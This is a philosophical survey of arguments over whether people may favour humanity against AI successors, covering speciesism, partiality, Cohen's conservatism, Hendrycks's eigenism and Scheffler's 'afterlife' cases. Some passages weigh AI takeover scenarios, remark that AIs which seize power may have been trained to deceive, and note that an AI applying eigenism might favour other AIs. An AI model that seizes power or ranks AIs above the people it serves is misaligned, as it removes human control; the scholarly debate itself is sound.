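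Savulescu also points out that doctors disconnect the feeding tubes of patients in a persistent vegetative state, which he takes as evidence that people value minds and not mere humanity. The teaching notes make a similar point about the burning building, that rescuers might not try as hard if they knew the person inside would never be conscious again. Grau replies with the philosopher Cora Diamond's example that we don't eat our dead. A corpse has no mind, but people still treat it as human. Diamond's example is compatible with Savulescu's, since people can care both about being human and about having a mind. But because rescuers normally assume that the people inside a burning building have both, that case doesn't show which of the two motivates them.

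Savulescu says that people may resist the aliens out of self-interest even when morality requires them to give up their lives. Grau complains that this changes the subject, because Williams asked whether resistance could be morally right. Savulescu's conclusion is close to Shiller's. He writes that we might have reason to save or create "vastly superior lives, rather than continue the human line".

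### Loyalty and the difference between helping and harming

Jeff McMahan accepts that relationships can give people special reasons, but doubts that these reasons can support Williams's defence of favouring humans. He makes two objections in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor. One is that special relationships strengthen reasons to help someone much more than reasons not to harm them. A parent has a stronger reason to save her own child than a stranger's, but it would be absurd to think she has a much weaker reason not to kill the stranger's child. Similarly, even if belonging to the same species gives people a stronger reason to help humans, it does not make harming anyone else much easier to justify.

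McMahan's other objection is that relationships differ in importance. Being someone's parent matters enormously, while being fellow citizens makes little difference to what strangers owe each other. He places sharing a species among the least important relationships, alongside sharing a race. Grau would deny that the two are alike, since he thinks humanity is more than a biological category. But some AIs might come to share whatever else it includes, such as a common language or way of life, and some humans might lack it.

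McMahan's alternative is moral individualism, the view that a being's moral status depends on its own characteristics and not on the group it belongs to. *Our Fellow Creatures* (McMahan, 2005) defends this view and rejects the idea that taking part in a distinctively human form of life gives all humans a higher status than any animal. McMahan also warns in *The ethics of killing* that favouring one's own species may make people less sensitive to everyone else, as nationalism often does. Someone who began by merely preferring humans could end up indifferent to what happens to AIs.

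Cora Diamond thinks Singer and McMahan both misunderstand Williams, and she connects his essay to his wider criticism of moral theory. The text supports her on at least one point. McMahan treats the essay as an argument against vegetarians, but Williams says that concern for animals is part of being humane, and that opponents of speciesism "quite often have a point" about particular policies. He is arguing against the claim that favouring humans is a prejudice. Still, McMahan's distinction between helping and harming does not depend on Williams's view of eating meat, and Williams does not answer it in the essay.

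### Whether people favour humans or persons

Singer assumes that most people favour humans as such. Savulescu thinks they really care about the kind of mind humans have, and the philosopher Shelly Kagan suspects something similar. Kagan points out that nobody watching Lex Luthor try to kill Superman, or the alien dying in the film *E.T.*, thinks the character's pain counts for less because he comes from another planet. Kagan suggests that most supposed speciesists are really a kind of personist, someone who thinks that what counts morally is being a person, meaning a rational and self-aware being, rather than being human. To cover humans with severe mental disabilities, Kagan extends personism to "modal persons", who either are persons or could have been.

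If Kagan is right, most people have no basic objection to AI successors who are persons. They could still object that the successors might not be persons, or that a takeover would kill existing persons. If neither was a concern, they should not care whether the next civilisation was human, just as they should not care that Superman isn't human.

François Jaquet (2025), in *Ours Is a Speciesist World, Really*, argues against Kagan that most people are speciesists. He imagines a woman who is rude to black people but thinks Asians and Latinos count as much as whites. She is still a racist, he argues, so someone who mistreats animals can still be a speciesist even if he would treat clever aliens as equals. Jaquet also cites an experiment by Lucius Caviola and colleagues as evidence that many people would not treat such aliens as equals. Over half the participants would save a human before an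 equally intelligent alien, while only a third would toss a coin to decide.

He also tests the extended version of personism with a story set in 2040. Doctors have invented a gene therapy that could make any fish rational and self-aware, but they use it only on humans. Every fish could now have been a person, yet people would surely go on treating fish as they do today. Software raises the same problem. If different training would have turned a simple program into a person, the program would already be a modal person, which few people would accept.

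In another of Jaquet's cases, an engineer invents glasses that show a bright aura around anyone who is a person. If people used "human" only as a convenient sign of personhood, they would buy the glasses and start treating humans without an aura as badly as they treat animals. Jaquet finds this very hard to believe, and the case does suggest that being human matters to people apart from personhood.

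Kagan's own examples also support his case less than they seem to. Superman looks human and grew up among humans, so he might count as human in Grau's everyday sense. Williams had already complained that films make the nice aliens furry or cute, like E.T., and the nasty ones slimy or "rigid and metallic". Sympathy for E.T. is therefore little evidence of how people would feel about a machine that looked like a machine.

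### Whether evolution discredits the preference

Kagan also defended speciesists against the charge of prejudice. He thinks a prejudiced person holds a belief on evidence that they would not accept for other beliefs of the same sort. Someone who generally trusts moral intuitions and has a strong intuition that humans matter more does not do this. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* gives a different argument for the same conclusion. Able, well-informed and sincere philosophers disagree about speciesism, and they cannot recognise these qualities in one another while also calling one another irrational, dismissive of evidence or ill-intentioned. But this argument clears speciesists of prejudice only if every prejudiced person has at least one of those faults. A well-meaning employer who has read all the research on discrimination may still be biased without noticing it.

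In *Speciesism and Tribalism*, Jaquet attacks the intuition itself with a debunking argument, which tries to show that a belief is unjustified because of where it comes from. His example is Pam, who comes home from a night out and sees a kangaroo at her kitchen table. Then she remembers eating mushrooms that cause hallucinations of marsupials. There might still be a kangaroo, but she no longer has a good reason to think so.

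The mushrooms in Jaquet's argument stand for tribalism, the tendency to favour members of one's own group. People sort themselves into groups easily. In one experiment, participants discriminated against an opposing group even though they knew the researchers had assigned everyone at random. Jaquet argues that people treat animals as an outgroup in much the same way. When matching names with words in a study, British participants linked animal words such as "pet" and "wild" with French names more often than with English ones.

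Jaquet gives two reasons to distrust moral beliefs that come from tribalism. Tribalism evolved because it helped people survive and reproduce, so it would lead them to moral truths only by accident. It has also produced many false beliefs, including racist ones. He concludes that the belief that humans matter more is unjustified. The belief could still be true, but he thinks opposing intuitions, such as that we should not treat peaceful and intelligent aliens as we treat animals, now outweigh it.

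He combines this with an earlier argument that people also play down animals' interests because they feel uncomfortable about eating them. If C₁ is someone's confidence that humans matter more, and C₂ and C₃ are the parts of it that come from this discomfort and from tribalism, then their justified confidence is at most

C₁ − (C₂ + C₃).

Suppose someone is 90 per cent confident that humans matter more than animals, and that discomfort about meat accounts for 20 points of that confidence and tribalism for 30 (the figures are invented). At most 40 per cent confidence would then be justified, and the person should stop believing that humans matter more. Discomfort about meat would not affect the belief that humans matter more than AIs. If the person held that belief with equal confidence and only tribalism distorted it, up to 60 per cent confidence could be justified. Jaquet's case against favouring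 humans over animals is therefore stronger than the same case would be for AIs, unless people also play down the interests of AIs because they want to go on using them.

Partiality to kin is a harder case, because love for one's children surely evolved too. Jaquet replies that this partiality comes from a different mechanism, kin altruism, whereas tribalism evolved to help large groups of strangers cooperate. But he accepts that evolution may also discredit beliefs about special duties to family.

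Jaquet's first reason for distrust applies to any moral belief that evolution shaped, including the belief that parents may favour their children, even if a different mechanism produced it. If that reason is good, a mother has no more justification for thinking that she should put her own child first than a speciesist has for putting humans first. His second reason may treat the two beliefs differently, but kin altruism has also been an unreliable guide, convincing many people that their own son deserved a job or a throne. Anyone who is sure that parents may favour their children therefore has grounds to doubt at least the first of Jaquet's reasons, while someone willing to give up both kinds of partiality can accept both.

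The argument is also narrower than it first seems, because it is about the belief that humans matter more from any standpoint, which Panickssery and Williams do not hold. Panickssery says that she prefers her own kind, and a preference can't be false. But the claim that it is acceptable for her to act on that preference when others stand to lose is a moral belief, and that belief might well have tribal origins.

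### Preferring humans and preventing successors

The charge of prejudice is strongest against someone who thinks humans count for more from every standpoint but cannot say why. It is weaker against someone who claims only loyalty to humans, because people accept many loyalties that no neutral observer would share. Williams noticed that people who disapprove of group loyalty in the powerful often respect it, up to a point, in those under threat, so racism is not the only possible analogy. Humans are the powerful group in relation to today's AI systems, but in relation to a superior successor they would be more like a group under threat, such as the Basques.

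Loyalty to humans can justify some acts but not others. It is enough to justify having children instead of building AI successors, since AIs that nobody creates have lost nothing. People would not need it to justify resisting AIs that tried to kill them, because a person of any species may act in self-defence. And if McMahan is right about harm, it could not justify killing peaceful AIs that were already persons, or taking what belonged to them, just as loyalty to the Basques would not justify doing the same to Spaniards.

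Loyalty to humanity gives little support for stopping other people from building successors, which is the case that matters most now. Page and Faggella are human too, and they do not feel bound to keep humans in control of the world. A resister can call them disloyal, but they may not care. To justify stopping them by law, she would need to show that they were endangering people who had never agreed to the risk, or deciding for everyone without asking. They would have reason to accept both complaints even if they felt no loyalty to humanity.

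## Partiality to humanity and attachment to what exists

Williams thought that loyalty to humans needed no further justification. His view therefore gives people who don't feel that loyalty no argument to assess, and it leaves open how much the loyalty could justify. Other philosophers have tried to derive a preference for humans from a valuable relationship, from the fact that humanity already exists, or from the parts of their identity that people share. All these theories imply that replacing humans with something better is not always an improvement. None of them requires that human interests count for more from every standpoint.

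### Reasons of partiality

Savulescu rejected nearly all of Williams's argument but later helped write a more cautious version of it. In *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016) ask whether people who oppose human enhancement (the use of drugs or genetic technology to improve human traits) could reasonably want to keep human nature because it is ours, even if it is nothing special in itself.

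A reason of partiality is a moral reason that exists only because of an attachment someone values for its own sake. Suppose a man on a pier has time to save either two people drowning on the left or one person drowning on the right. Normally he should save the two. But if the one is his brother, it seems permissible to save him instead. A bystander with no brother in the water would still have to save the two.

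Extending this from families to large groups raises what Pugh and colleagues call the discriminatory partiality objection. The man on the pier could not justify saving the one person on the grounds that they shared a race or sex. If belonging to a group were enough, racism would be as justified as love for a brother. Pugh and colleagues answer that the attachment must be valuable, so anyone who favours humans must say what makes the tie between humans valuable.

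The philosopher John Cottingham proposed testing a partiality by asking whether most plausible plans for a flourishing human life would have to include it. Love of family passes this test, but partiality to one's own race fails, since the evidence suggests that people have more opportunity to flourish in societies that give it up. Pugh and colleagues object that this makes the wrongness of racism depend on how the evidence happened to turn out. Other philosophers ask instead whether the relationship behind the partiality is valuable in itself.

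To test whether being human matters beyond being a person, they change Williams's burning building case so that the rescuer must choose between a human and a kind, self-aware alien. They think the rescuer must save the alien if the human is permanently unconscious. If the human is self-aware too, they find it plausible that the rescuer may choose the human. Both victims are then persons, so only a tie to the rescuer could favour the human.

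They suggest that the tie is a shared history. Humans developed language, reason and self-awareness over a long biological and cultural period that they share only with each other, although they share earlier history with chimpanzees. On this account, belonging to the same species does not matter in itself.

Races and nations, like humanity, have histories, and the philosopher Thomas Hurka has used shared history to defend partiality to compatriots. But all humans share the history that produced reason and self-awareness, so that history can't justify favouring some humans over others. This leaves open whether the narrower history of a race or nation could.

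Pugh and colleagues think a reason of this kind would be very weak and might apply only after people had met their duties to non-human persons. They also admit that Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, two of the philosophers whose accounts they use, doubt that partiality to humanity makes sense at all.

### From improving humans to replacing them

Pugh and colleagues conclude that partiality to humanity can limit enhancement but cannot rule it out. It is a weak reason against enhancement, and is outweighed if enhancement is necessary to protect persons. Savulescu and Ingmar Persson have argued, for example, that people may need to use technology to make themselves more moral, to prevent a small group from destroying everyone. Many enhancements also preserve what people value about being human. For example, a drug that slowed ageing would protect memory, hearing and mobility.

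That last point does not help the case for AI successors, who would preserve no human lives. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, imagined a couple, Charles and Charlotte, whose marriage is suffering from Charles's pathological envy. Nobody would be disloyal if Charles took a drug that reduced his envy, but Charlotte would be replacing him if she left him for a man who was never envious. Love is compatible with hoping that someone will change, but not with wanting to swap them for someone better. Partiality to humanity is therefore a better objection to AI successors than to the enhanced humans the theory was meant for.

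Attachment to what exists is still a weak reason to reject AI successors. Like loyalty to humans, it might be enough to justify not creating them, but once AIs exist and are persons, their claims take priority over both. A government could then give a human the last of a scarce resource when an AI had an equal claim, but it could not give humans ten times as much as AIs.

If partiality to humanity applies only when other claims are equal, it permits much less than Panickssery's comparison of humanity with her family would. A man may save his brother instead of two strangers, but this limit would not let him save one human stranger instead of two aliens.

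The appeal to history also excludes AIs less clearly than it seems to. No AI helped to develop human language or reason, but neither did a newborn baby, who inherits them. If inheriting them is enough, an AI that learned them from human writing has some claim to belong. If belonging also requires human ancestors, it depends partly on biology, and Pugh and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on species membership. They mention a common "cultural and biological history", and AIs could share at most the cultural part.

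### Cohen's conservatism

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that people have reason to keep valuable things simply because they already exist. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defended "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could replace it. He was arguing against people who treat things as mere containers of value, and who would therefore exchange any painting, friendship or person for a slightly better one.

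Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing a thing beyond the amount of value it has. Particular value belongs to a valuable thing as the individual thing it is. Pugh and colleagues imagine that builders could put up a grander pyramid at Giza only by demolishing the Great Pyramid. On Cohen's view, they have a reason to keep the old one even though the new one would be better. Personal value comes from a thing's relation to the person who values it. A family might keep a shabby dining table because a much-loved relative built it or because of the conversations they have had around it, reasons a stranger would not have.

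Cohen thought that humans have a certain kind of value and that there is an additional reason to preserve them, "which is that they are us". He would not want to remove all of humanity's faults, because some, such as envy, may be part of the whole that people cherish. He also described a man who replaces his flesh bit by bit with perfect artificial parts, and called this ghastly. Someone who shared that reaction would object to people gradually turning themselves into machines as well as to machines built from scratch.

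Only personal value is partial to humans. A visitor from another planet would have the same reason as a human to preserve humanity for its particular value, just as tourists from every country have reason to preserve the pyramid. By the same reasoning, if a valuable AI civilisation already existed, humans would have a reason not to replace it.

Pugh and colleagues suspect that our history with a thing matters more than its mere existence. They suppose that Michelangelo could have made a better statue, an Eve, by destroying his David and reusing its rare material. Most people would want to keep the David. But if he had just finished the Eve and immediately thought of a better use for the material, few people would object to his destroying the Eve. It would exist and be beautiful, but nobody would have had time to form a history with it. If this is right, a newly trained AI has little claim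 based on history against being replaced by its next version, while humanity has a very strong claim against being replaced.

### How much better a replacement would have to be

Cohen did not think either kind of value was absolute. If the replacement is good enough, people may destroy the old thing, though they should regret the loss. A family should not put down their old, arthritic dog because a friend has offered them a livelier puppy, but it might be right to do so if the dog were blind, very ill and in pain, though they should still mourn her. Cohen also held that justice always outweighs the bias towards existing things, so he could not use that bias to defend a human civilisation that treated its AIs unjustly.

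Cohen gave no way of working out how good a replacement must be to outweigh the reason to keep what already exists. This is a serious gap in any reply to Shiller that relies on that reason, because Shiller says humans should give way only when the gain is very large, which is when the reason is most likely to be outweighed. Conservatism is a stronger objection to replacing humanity for a small improvement, but hardly anyone proposes that.

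The implications of conservatism also depend on which existing thing is to be preserved. People now alive exist, but their great-grandchildren and most AI successors do not. If the aim is to preserve each living person, conservatism rules out killing them but not Shiller's plan, in which they live out their lives and have no children. Pugh and colleagues note that it even favours extending the lives of existing people over creating new generations. Barnett compared AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, and a conservative of this kind would have reason to regret both.

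To object to Shiller's plan, a conservative has to treat humanity as a single lasting thing. Cohen thought of All Souls College in Oxford this way. He wanted it to remain the same college, but it could still change in some ways, such as by installing plumbing and electricity. Pugh and colleagues add that a glass tower in the middle of its main quad would be a violation, even if it were built very slowly. Slowly replacing humans with AIs might be a violation for the same reason, depending on what has to continue for humanity to survive.

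Existing things also keep changing, which is a problem for Cohen's view. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines All Souls turning into a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want to reverse this, but if the new All Souls has any value of its own, his principle gives a reason to preserve it and none to restore the old one. Likewise, the day after an AI takeover, a conservative who had opposed the AIs would have a reason to protect them, and the principle would give no reason to bring humans back.

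Scheffler's version avoids this by making the reason depend on people's attachments. A survivor who still valued humanity would have a reason to restore it, but no such reason to preserve AIs she had not learned to value. Nebel objects that people ought to preserve some things that nobody yet values, such as an unseen wilderness or an overlooked masterpiece.

Nebel himself proposes that people should preserve a thing when it is worth caring about for its own sake and survival would be good for it. He argues that we should care about a person's life because it is good for that person, not because it contains a quantity of goodness. A replacement can't make up for the loss of that life, because one person's good is not the same as anyone else's. The theory also gives no one a reason to create the replacement for its own sake, since on a common view nobody is better off for having come into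 existence.

This theory explains the resistance to replacement without appealing to species. A self-aware AI would get the same protection as a human. Applied to individual people, though, the theory gives little reason to oppose a voluntary and gradual succession, because nobody's life ends early. Nebel is inclined to extend it to friendships, ecosystems and works of art, and a culture or the whole of humanity might qualify too. But including humanity would require explaining how extinction could be bad for humanity beyond being bad for individual humans.

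Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, points out that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting historical significance as valuable in itself. The new pyramid might be more beautiful, but it would not be 4,500 years old. If humanity's long history is valuable in this way, an impartial AI would have a reason to preserve it too, but a large enough gain in wellbeing could outweigh that reason.

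### Whether conservatism is status quo bias

An attachment to what exists might simply be status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs because it is the current one. In the experiments that revealed it, researchers gave two groups the same options but told one group that a particular option was already in place, and more people in that group chose it. The Coca-Cola Company encountered the same tendency in 1985, when it replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done much better in blind taste tests. Customers were furious, although they didn't dislike the taste.

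In 2006, Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord proposed the reversal test for status quo bias. The test is to ask people who oppose a change in one direction whether they would also oppose a change in the other. People who oppose raising human intelligence would usually oppose lowering it too, so they seem to think its present level is the best possible. That would be a remarkable coincidence, and if they can't explain why the present level is best, they are probably biased.

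Shiller made a similar point about human imperfections, and the test is easy to apply to successors. Someone might refuse to replace humans with either slightly less happy beings or slightly happier ones.

A conservative can refuse both changes without believing that human happiness is already at the ideal level. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel (2015) argues that she has a reason to refuse both because each would destroy something valuable that exists. She prefers the status quo because it is the status quo, so she has status quo bias, but Nebel thinks the bias is rational in such cases. Cohen had denied that the test applied to him, because Bostrom and Ord were discussing beliefs about how good outcomes are and he was not. Nebel rejects this defence because a world in which people preserve what they have reason to preserve may be better in that respect.

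In a passage quoted in LessWrong's *reversal test*, Bostrom and Ord say that the test does not show that preferring the status quo is always unjustified. People who prefer it need a reason, and conservatism provides one. Someone who suspects that conservatism is itself a form of status quo bias will want independent evidence for it.

Nebel's best evidence comes from love for particular people. In the Bible, God lets Satan kill Job's children and later gives him ten more. Few people think the new children make up for the old ones. But people who find the story appalling may be objecting to the killing rather than the replacement. The statue and pyramid examples avoid this problem because nobody dies, though they provide weaker reasons to preserve what exists.

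An opponent of AI successors can pass the reversal test without being a conservative. Nebel lists transition costs and uncertainty among the ordinary reasons for keeping things as they are. Doubt about whether the successors would feel anything is one such reason.

### Eigenism and the measurement of connectedness

Neither Cohen nor Pugh and colleagues attach numbers to their reasons. Eigenism does. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that each agent should rank outcomes by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how closely each being is connected to that agent:

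S = Σ c × w.

Here w is a being's wellbeing and c is its connectedness to the agent judging. An egoist sets c to 1 for themselves and 0 for everyone else, while a utilitarian gives everyone the same c. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between, highest for oneself, lower for family and friends, and lower still for strangers.

He measures connectedness by treating a person's identity as a pattern of information, made up of tiles such as memories, values, habits and relationships. Another being is connected to the person to the extent that it carries the same tiles. But a tile that millions of others carry says little about who someone is, so Hendrycks divides the credit for each tile among all its carriers. He takes this method from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised it to divide the gains from a joint project. If the tiles are independent of one another, the connectedness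 of being i is

c(i) = (1 / H(u)) × Σ H(X) / n(X).

The sum covers every tile X that i shares with the agent. H(X) is the amount of information in X, n(X) is the number of beings that now carry X, and H(u) is the amount of information in the agent's whole pattern.

In an invented example, a woman's pattern contains 100 units of information. Sixty are memories that only she has, 30 she shares with her husband, and 10 are general knowledge she shares with a billion people. If shared units are divided equally among the people who have them, she gets all 60 private units and half of the 30, so her connectedness to her own pattern is about 0.75. Her husband's is about 0.15. The billion other people have a combined connectedness of about 0.1, or about one ten-billionth each.

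Hendrycks's estimates for a typical person follow the same pattern. He gives the person a weight of 0.577, a spouse 0.093, an only child 0.085, a best friend 0.020 and a foreign stranger about 6 × 10⁻¹³. An AI companion that has shared the person's private life for years gets 0.070, assuming it is sentient, while all 7.8 billion foreign strangers together get 0.0049. Making the AI companion slightly happier would therefore count about fourteen times as much as making all of those strangers happier by the same amount, so a person who follows eigenism could put a machine far ahead of most of humanity.

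### An exchange rate between humans and successors

The formula can compare a human future with an AI one. The table below also uses invented figures. In it, c is a whole group's connectedness to the pattern of whoever is judging, and w is the average wellbeing of the group's members.

| Future | c | w | c × w |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans survive | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| Successors ten times as happy replace them | 0.02 | 1,000 | 20 |
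| Successors fifty times as happy replace them | 0.02 | 5,000 | 100 |

The judge should keep the humans over the first group of successors, but should accept the second group. Each unit of human wellbeing is worth 25 units of the successors' (0.5 divided by 0.02), so the two futures are equally good when the successors' average wellbeing is 2,500. Graded partiality of this sort sets an exchange rate between human and successor wellbeing, so it will always favor the successors if their wellbeing is high enough.

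If the group's share is fixed, the number of successors makes no difference, because doubling it halves the connectedness of each one. This removes the force of the claim that 10²³ happy AIs would outweigh eight billion humans, but also much of the reason to care about 10²³ future humans. Hendrycks accepts this, and adds that information decays as it passes from one generation to the next. He expects beings a million years from now to share little or none of our pattern, even if they are our descendants. An eigenist therefore has much more reason to protect the next few generations than to ensure that humans rather than AIs eventually settle the galaxies.

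In an appendix, Hendrycks suggests a change that would come closer to a veto. For an irreplaceable person, he uses the logarithm of wellbeing, ln(w), instead of w. If death counts as zero wellbeing, ln(w) falls towards minus infinity as w approaches zero, so no finite gain to others could compensate for the death. But he then changes the formula to ln(w + 1) to cover suffering. This equals zero at death, so the loss is finite and a large enough gain to others can outweigh it.

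Hendrycks also says that dividing the credit among carriers prevents replacement, but his proof covers only the case where a flourishing community adds a vast number of strangers whose lives are barely worth living. The newcomers take some of the credit for widely shared tiles from happier people, so the total falls. If the newcomers were very happy, the same arithmetic would make the total rise.

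Suppose AIs far outnumber humans and carry a tenth of the human community's pattern, which humans also carry. The AIs then get nearly all the credit for that tenth.

| World | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Humans only | 1 × 100 | 100 |
| Humans and barely happy AIs | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1 | about 90 |
| Humans and very happy AIs | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,000 | 190 |
| Very happy AIs only | 0.1 × 1,000 | 100 |

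Under Eigenism, the best option is to create the very happy AIs and keep the humans. Removing the humans would lose 90 points, so it would be better only if the AIs could use the humans' land and energy to raise their own average wellbeing from 1,000 to above 1,900. Eigenism therefore defends humanity better than a simple choice between the two species suggests, but only if there is room for both.

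The formula's results also depend on who applies it. An AI that followed it would use its own pattern and might put other AIs first. Hendrycks accepts this and wants developers to build AIs that share long, private histories with particular people, so that an AI that lost those people would lose part of itself. He warns that an AI that knew everyone slightly would lose nothing of itself if it destroyed any one of them.

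### AIs that learned from human writing

AIs already carry a great deal of human information because developers train them on human text. Hendrycks gives each AI little credit for this, since millions of copies hold the same general knowledge and each one's connectedness is therefore tiny. But their combined connectedness need not be tiny. The more they outnumber humans, the closer their combined share gets to the whole fraction of the pattern that they have learned. If humans died out, AIs would get credit for all of that fraction, because the formula divides credit only among beings that still carry the tile.

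The size of the fraction depends on whose pattern it is. Most of one person's identity consists of private memories and relationships that never reached the internet. A community's identity, which Hendrycks describes in terms of laws, civic memory, mutual trust and local history, is much easier to find in writing. AIs trained on that writing might therefore score quite high when a government applies the formula for its people, but very low when one of them applies it for herself. Hendrycks says that generic AIs would share almost none of our history or projects, which seems true if sharing them means taking part in them, but less true if it means knowing about them.

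The measure has trouble distinguishing between knowing values and holding them. A historian of a brutal regime can know a great deal about its values without holding any of them. Similarly, an AI could predict human moral judgments perfectly without caring about any of the things they concern. Hendrycks leaves open whether connectedness should cover all information or only psychological contents such as beliefs and values. If it covers all information, a machine that had read everything could count as closely connected to humanity even if its only goal were to make paperclips.

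An AI that developed independently on another planet could also happen to think as humans do. Eigenism would count every tile it shared with humans, but Pugh and colleagues would give it no special standing, because it would have no history in common with humans.

### Objections to eigenism

In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog objects to eigenism mainly on the grounds that similarity doesn't matter morally. If two strangers are alike except that one shares his favourite colour, eigenism gives him slightly more reason to care about that one. If a stranger's child is more like him than his own child is, eigenism implies that he should save the stranger's child. Parents who favour their own children don't think they are favouring whoever resembles them most.

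He also objects that eigenism makes concern for others a kind of selfishness. It recommends helping a friend because the friend carries part of oneself, whereas people usually think they should do so for the friend's sake. Hendrycks embraces the description and calls love "enlarged self-concern", but he says connectedness need not be a matter of identity, so someone could keep the weights and justify them differently. The formula would then need another explanation for why strangers count for so little.

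Bentham's Bulldog also objects to the size of Hendrycks's weights, calculating that they make each person matter to himself 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does. Hendrycks's current estimates put the ratio above 900 billion. With weights this large, one person's enjoyment of a meal would outweigh feeding everyone in India. Hendrycks calls his estimates illustrative and says that people have stronger reasons not to harm strangers than to help them, because everyone benefits from a society that condemns cruelty. But AIs have that reason not to harm humans only as long as they benefit from such a society too.

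His most damaging objections are to how the theory divides credit. Under the theory, if a million exact copies of a torture victim were made and tortured too, he and the copies would share the concern that he alone would have received, so making them would be hardly bad. If an exact copy of Earth existed elsewhere in the universe, the death of everyone here would hardly matter. The theory also has similar implications to one that maximises average wellbeing. In a world where everyone was miserable, adding many slightly less miserable people would count as a great improvement. For the same reason, creating AIs that suffered slightly less than the humans could count as improving a miserable human world.

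Hendrycks writes that the discount for copies is not essential to eigenism. Without it, a million tortured copies would count a million times as much as one, as they surely should, but so would a million happy AIs. If each successor were as happy as a human and had a thousandth of a human's connectedness, just over eight trillion of them would outweigh all eight billion humans.

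## Thought experiments that separate the motives

Almost any motive would lead a person to reject a hostile AI takeover, so we need other cases to tell the motives apart. One method is to change one feature of the succession, keep the rest fixed, and see whether the person still objects. If she stops objecting once the successors are certain to be happy, she probably objected because she doubted they would be. If she still objects, she has at least one other reason.

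Scott Alexander tried a similar thought experiment on himself in *Should The Future Be Human?*. He had thought an unbridgeable difference in values separated Page from Musk, but found he could imagine stories that would put him on either side. In the optimistic story, future AIs are much like humans, only smarter, and perhaps resemble R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. A strict speciesist would side with Musk in every story.

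### What each motive predicts

In the starting case, AIs suddenly kill everyone and take over the world. These AIs may feel nothing, and they care about things humans don't. The table changes this case in one way at a time. Each column describes an imaginary person with only one of the motives, and all six object to the starting case.

| Change | Strict speciesism | Partiality | Attachment to what exists | Particular values | Rights and consent | Expected welfare |
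|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The successors are certainly conscious, and happier than humans | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects | Accepts |
| Everyone agrees and nobody dies early | Objects | Objects | Depends on what should last | Objects | Accepts | Objects |
| The successors are biological aliens | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects | Objects less |
| A choice between AIs with human values and humans with alien values | Humans | Depends on the tie | Depends on what should last | AIs | No preference | Whichever are happier |
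| Humans change gradually or upload themselves | Objects once they stop being human | Accepts | Accepts up to a point | Accepts if the values last | Accepts if people choose it | Accepts if the experiences last |
| The successors are certainly conscious, and ten or a thousand times happier | Objects | May switch | May switch | Objects | Objects | Accepts |

In the first row, only the person who cares about expected welfare should change her mind. If the gain is large enough, she has to accept the killings too. Anyone who can't accept them cares about something besides welfare.

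The person attached to what exists might or might not object to the case in the second row, as with Shiller's plan. Her answer depends on whether she wants to preserve the people now alive or humanity as a whole.

The aliens are a useful comparison because they are no more human than the AIs. Williams's resisters would defend humanity against both, so someone who would accept alien successors but not AI ones cannot be acting on loyalty to humans alone. In an exchange with Barnett, one effective altruist said that a universe run by aliens might have 50 to 90 per cent of the value of one run by humans, but that AIs which had seized power would probably achieve only 10 to 30 per cent. Barnett suspected a bias towards evolved or biological beings. He found it strange to expect aliens to have better values than AIs, since AIs learn from human data.

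The other man answered that if AIs managed to seize power, their makers had probably failed to give them good values, and might even have trained them to deceive people. He also said that aliens are in much the same position as humans, so humans should be fairly willing to swap places with them. His first answer exposes a flaw in the comparison, because the AIs had rebelled and nobody had said the aliens did. A test for bias against machines would need both groups to come to power in the same way.

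### Taking away the early deaths

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses a pair of cases to separate grief for particular people from concern for humanity. By "afterlife" he means only that other people go on living after one's own death. In his doomsday case, you will live a normal lifespan, but you know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. He expects that most people would be deeply dismayed and would lose interest in projects such as looking for a cure for cancer. He also thinks that few would add up all the future joy and torture the asteroid would prevent before deciding whether to be sorry.

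But the asteroid also kills everyone you love, which would be horrifying even if the rest of humanity survived. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *Children of Men*, in which all humans have become infertile. Nobody has to die early, yet he still expects widespread apathy and despair. He considers whether people would despair only because nobody would look after them in old age, and replies that robot carers would hardly make them feel better. He concludes that the deaths of loved ones and the end of humanity would each be enough to horrify people.

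Scheffler doubts that people in the infertile world would be any happier if they had always known they were the last generation. A critic might say they despair because they grew up expecting humanity to continue. If the critic is right, people who grew up expecting AI successors might not mind them much.

The infertile world resembles Shiller's plan in that humanity ends without early deaths, but nobody chose this and nobody comes afterwards. Because it has no successors, we can't use it to learn what people think of them. Scheffler adds some in a footnote, where he imagines a new species of nonhuman persons suddenly appearing just as humans are about to disappear. He thinks this might provide some consolation, depending on what the new species was like and how its history related to ours, but he doubts that it would seem as good as the survival of humans.

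Part of Scheffler's explanation is that people want a personal connection to the future. They like to picture it as a party they had to leave early rather than a gathering of strangers. This gives them a reason to prefer human successors, but perhaps not over AIs that had lived among them and would remember them. Scheffler also thinks that human survival matters to people apart from the survival of their values, and he does not explain that by personal connection alone.

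Even a voluntary end to the human species could be bad for the last generation, since much of their work would come to nothing. Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the strongest reasons to prolong the species are of this kind and belong mainly to the last few generations. Some generation has to be the last, so delay passes the loss on to other people. Someone who objects to a voluntary succession might therefore be worried about her own unfinished work. This worry should disappear if the successors would carry that work on.

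### Successors who carry on the work

Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial successors could do exactly that. His argument runs as follows.

1. Our lives have more meaning if human-like beings will go on living after we die.
2. We have reason to pursue projects that make this more likely.
3. Artificial offspring that shared our outlook but lacked many of our physical weaknesses would be more likely to last than biological descendants.
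4. So we have reason to create them.

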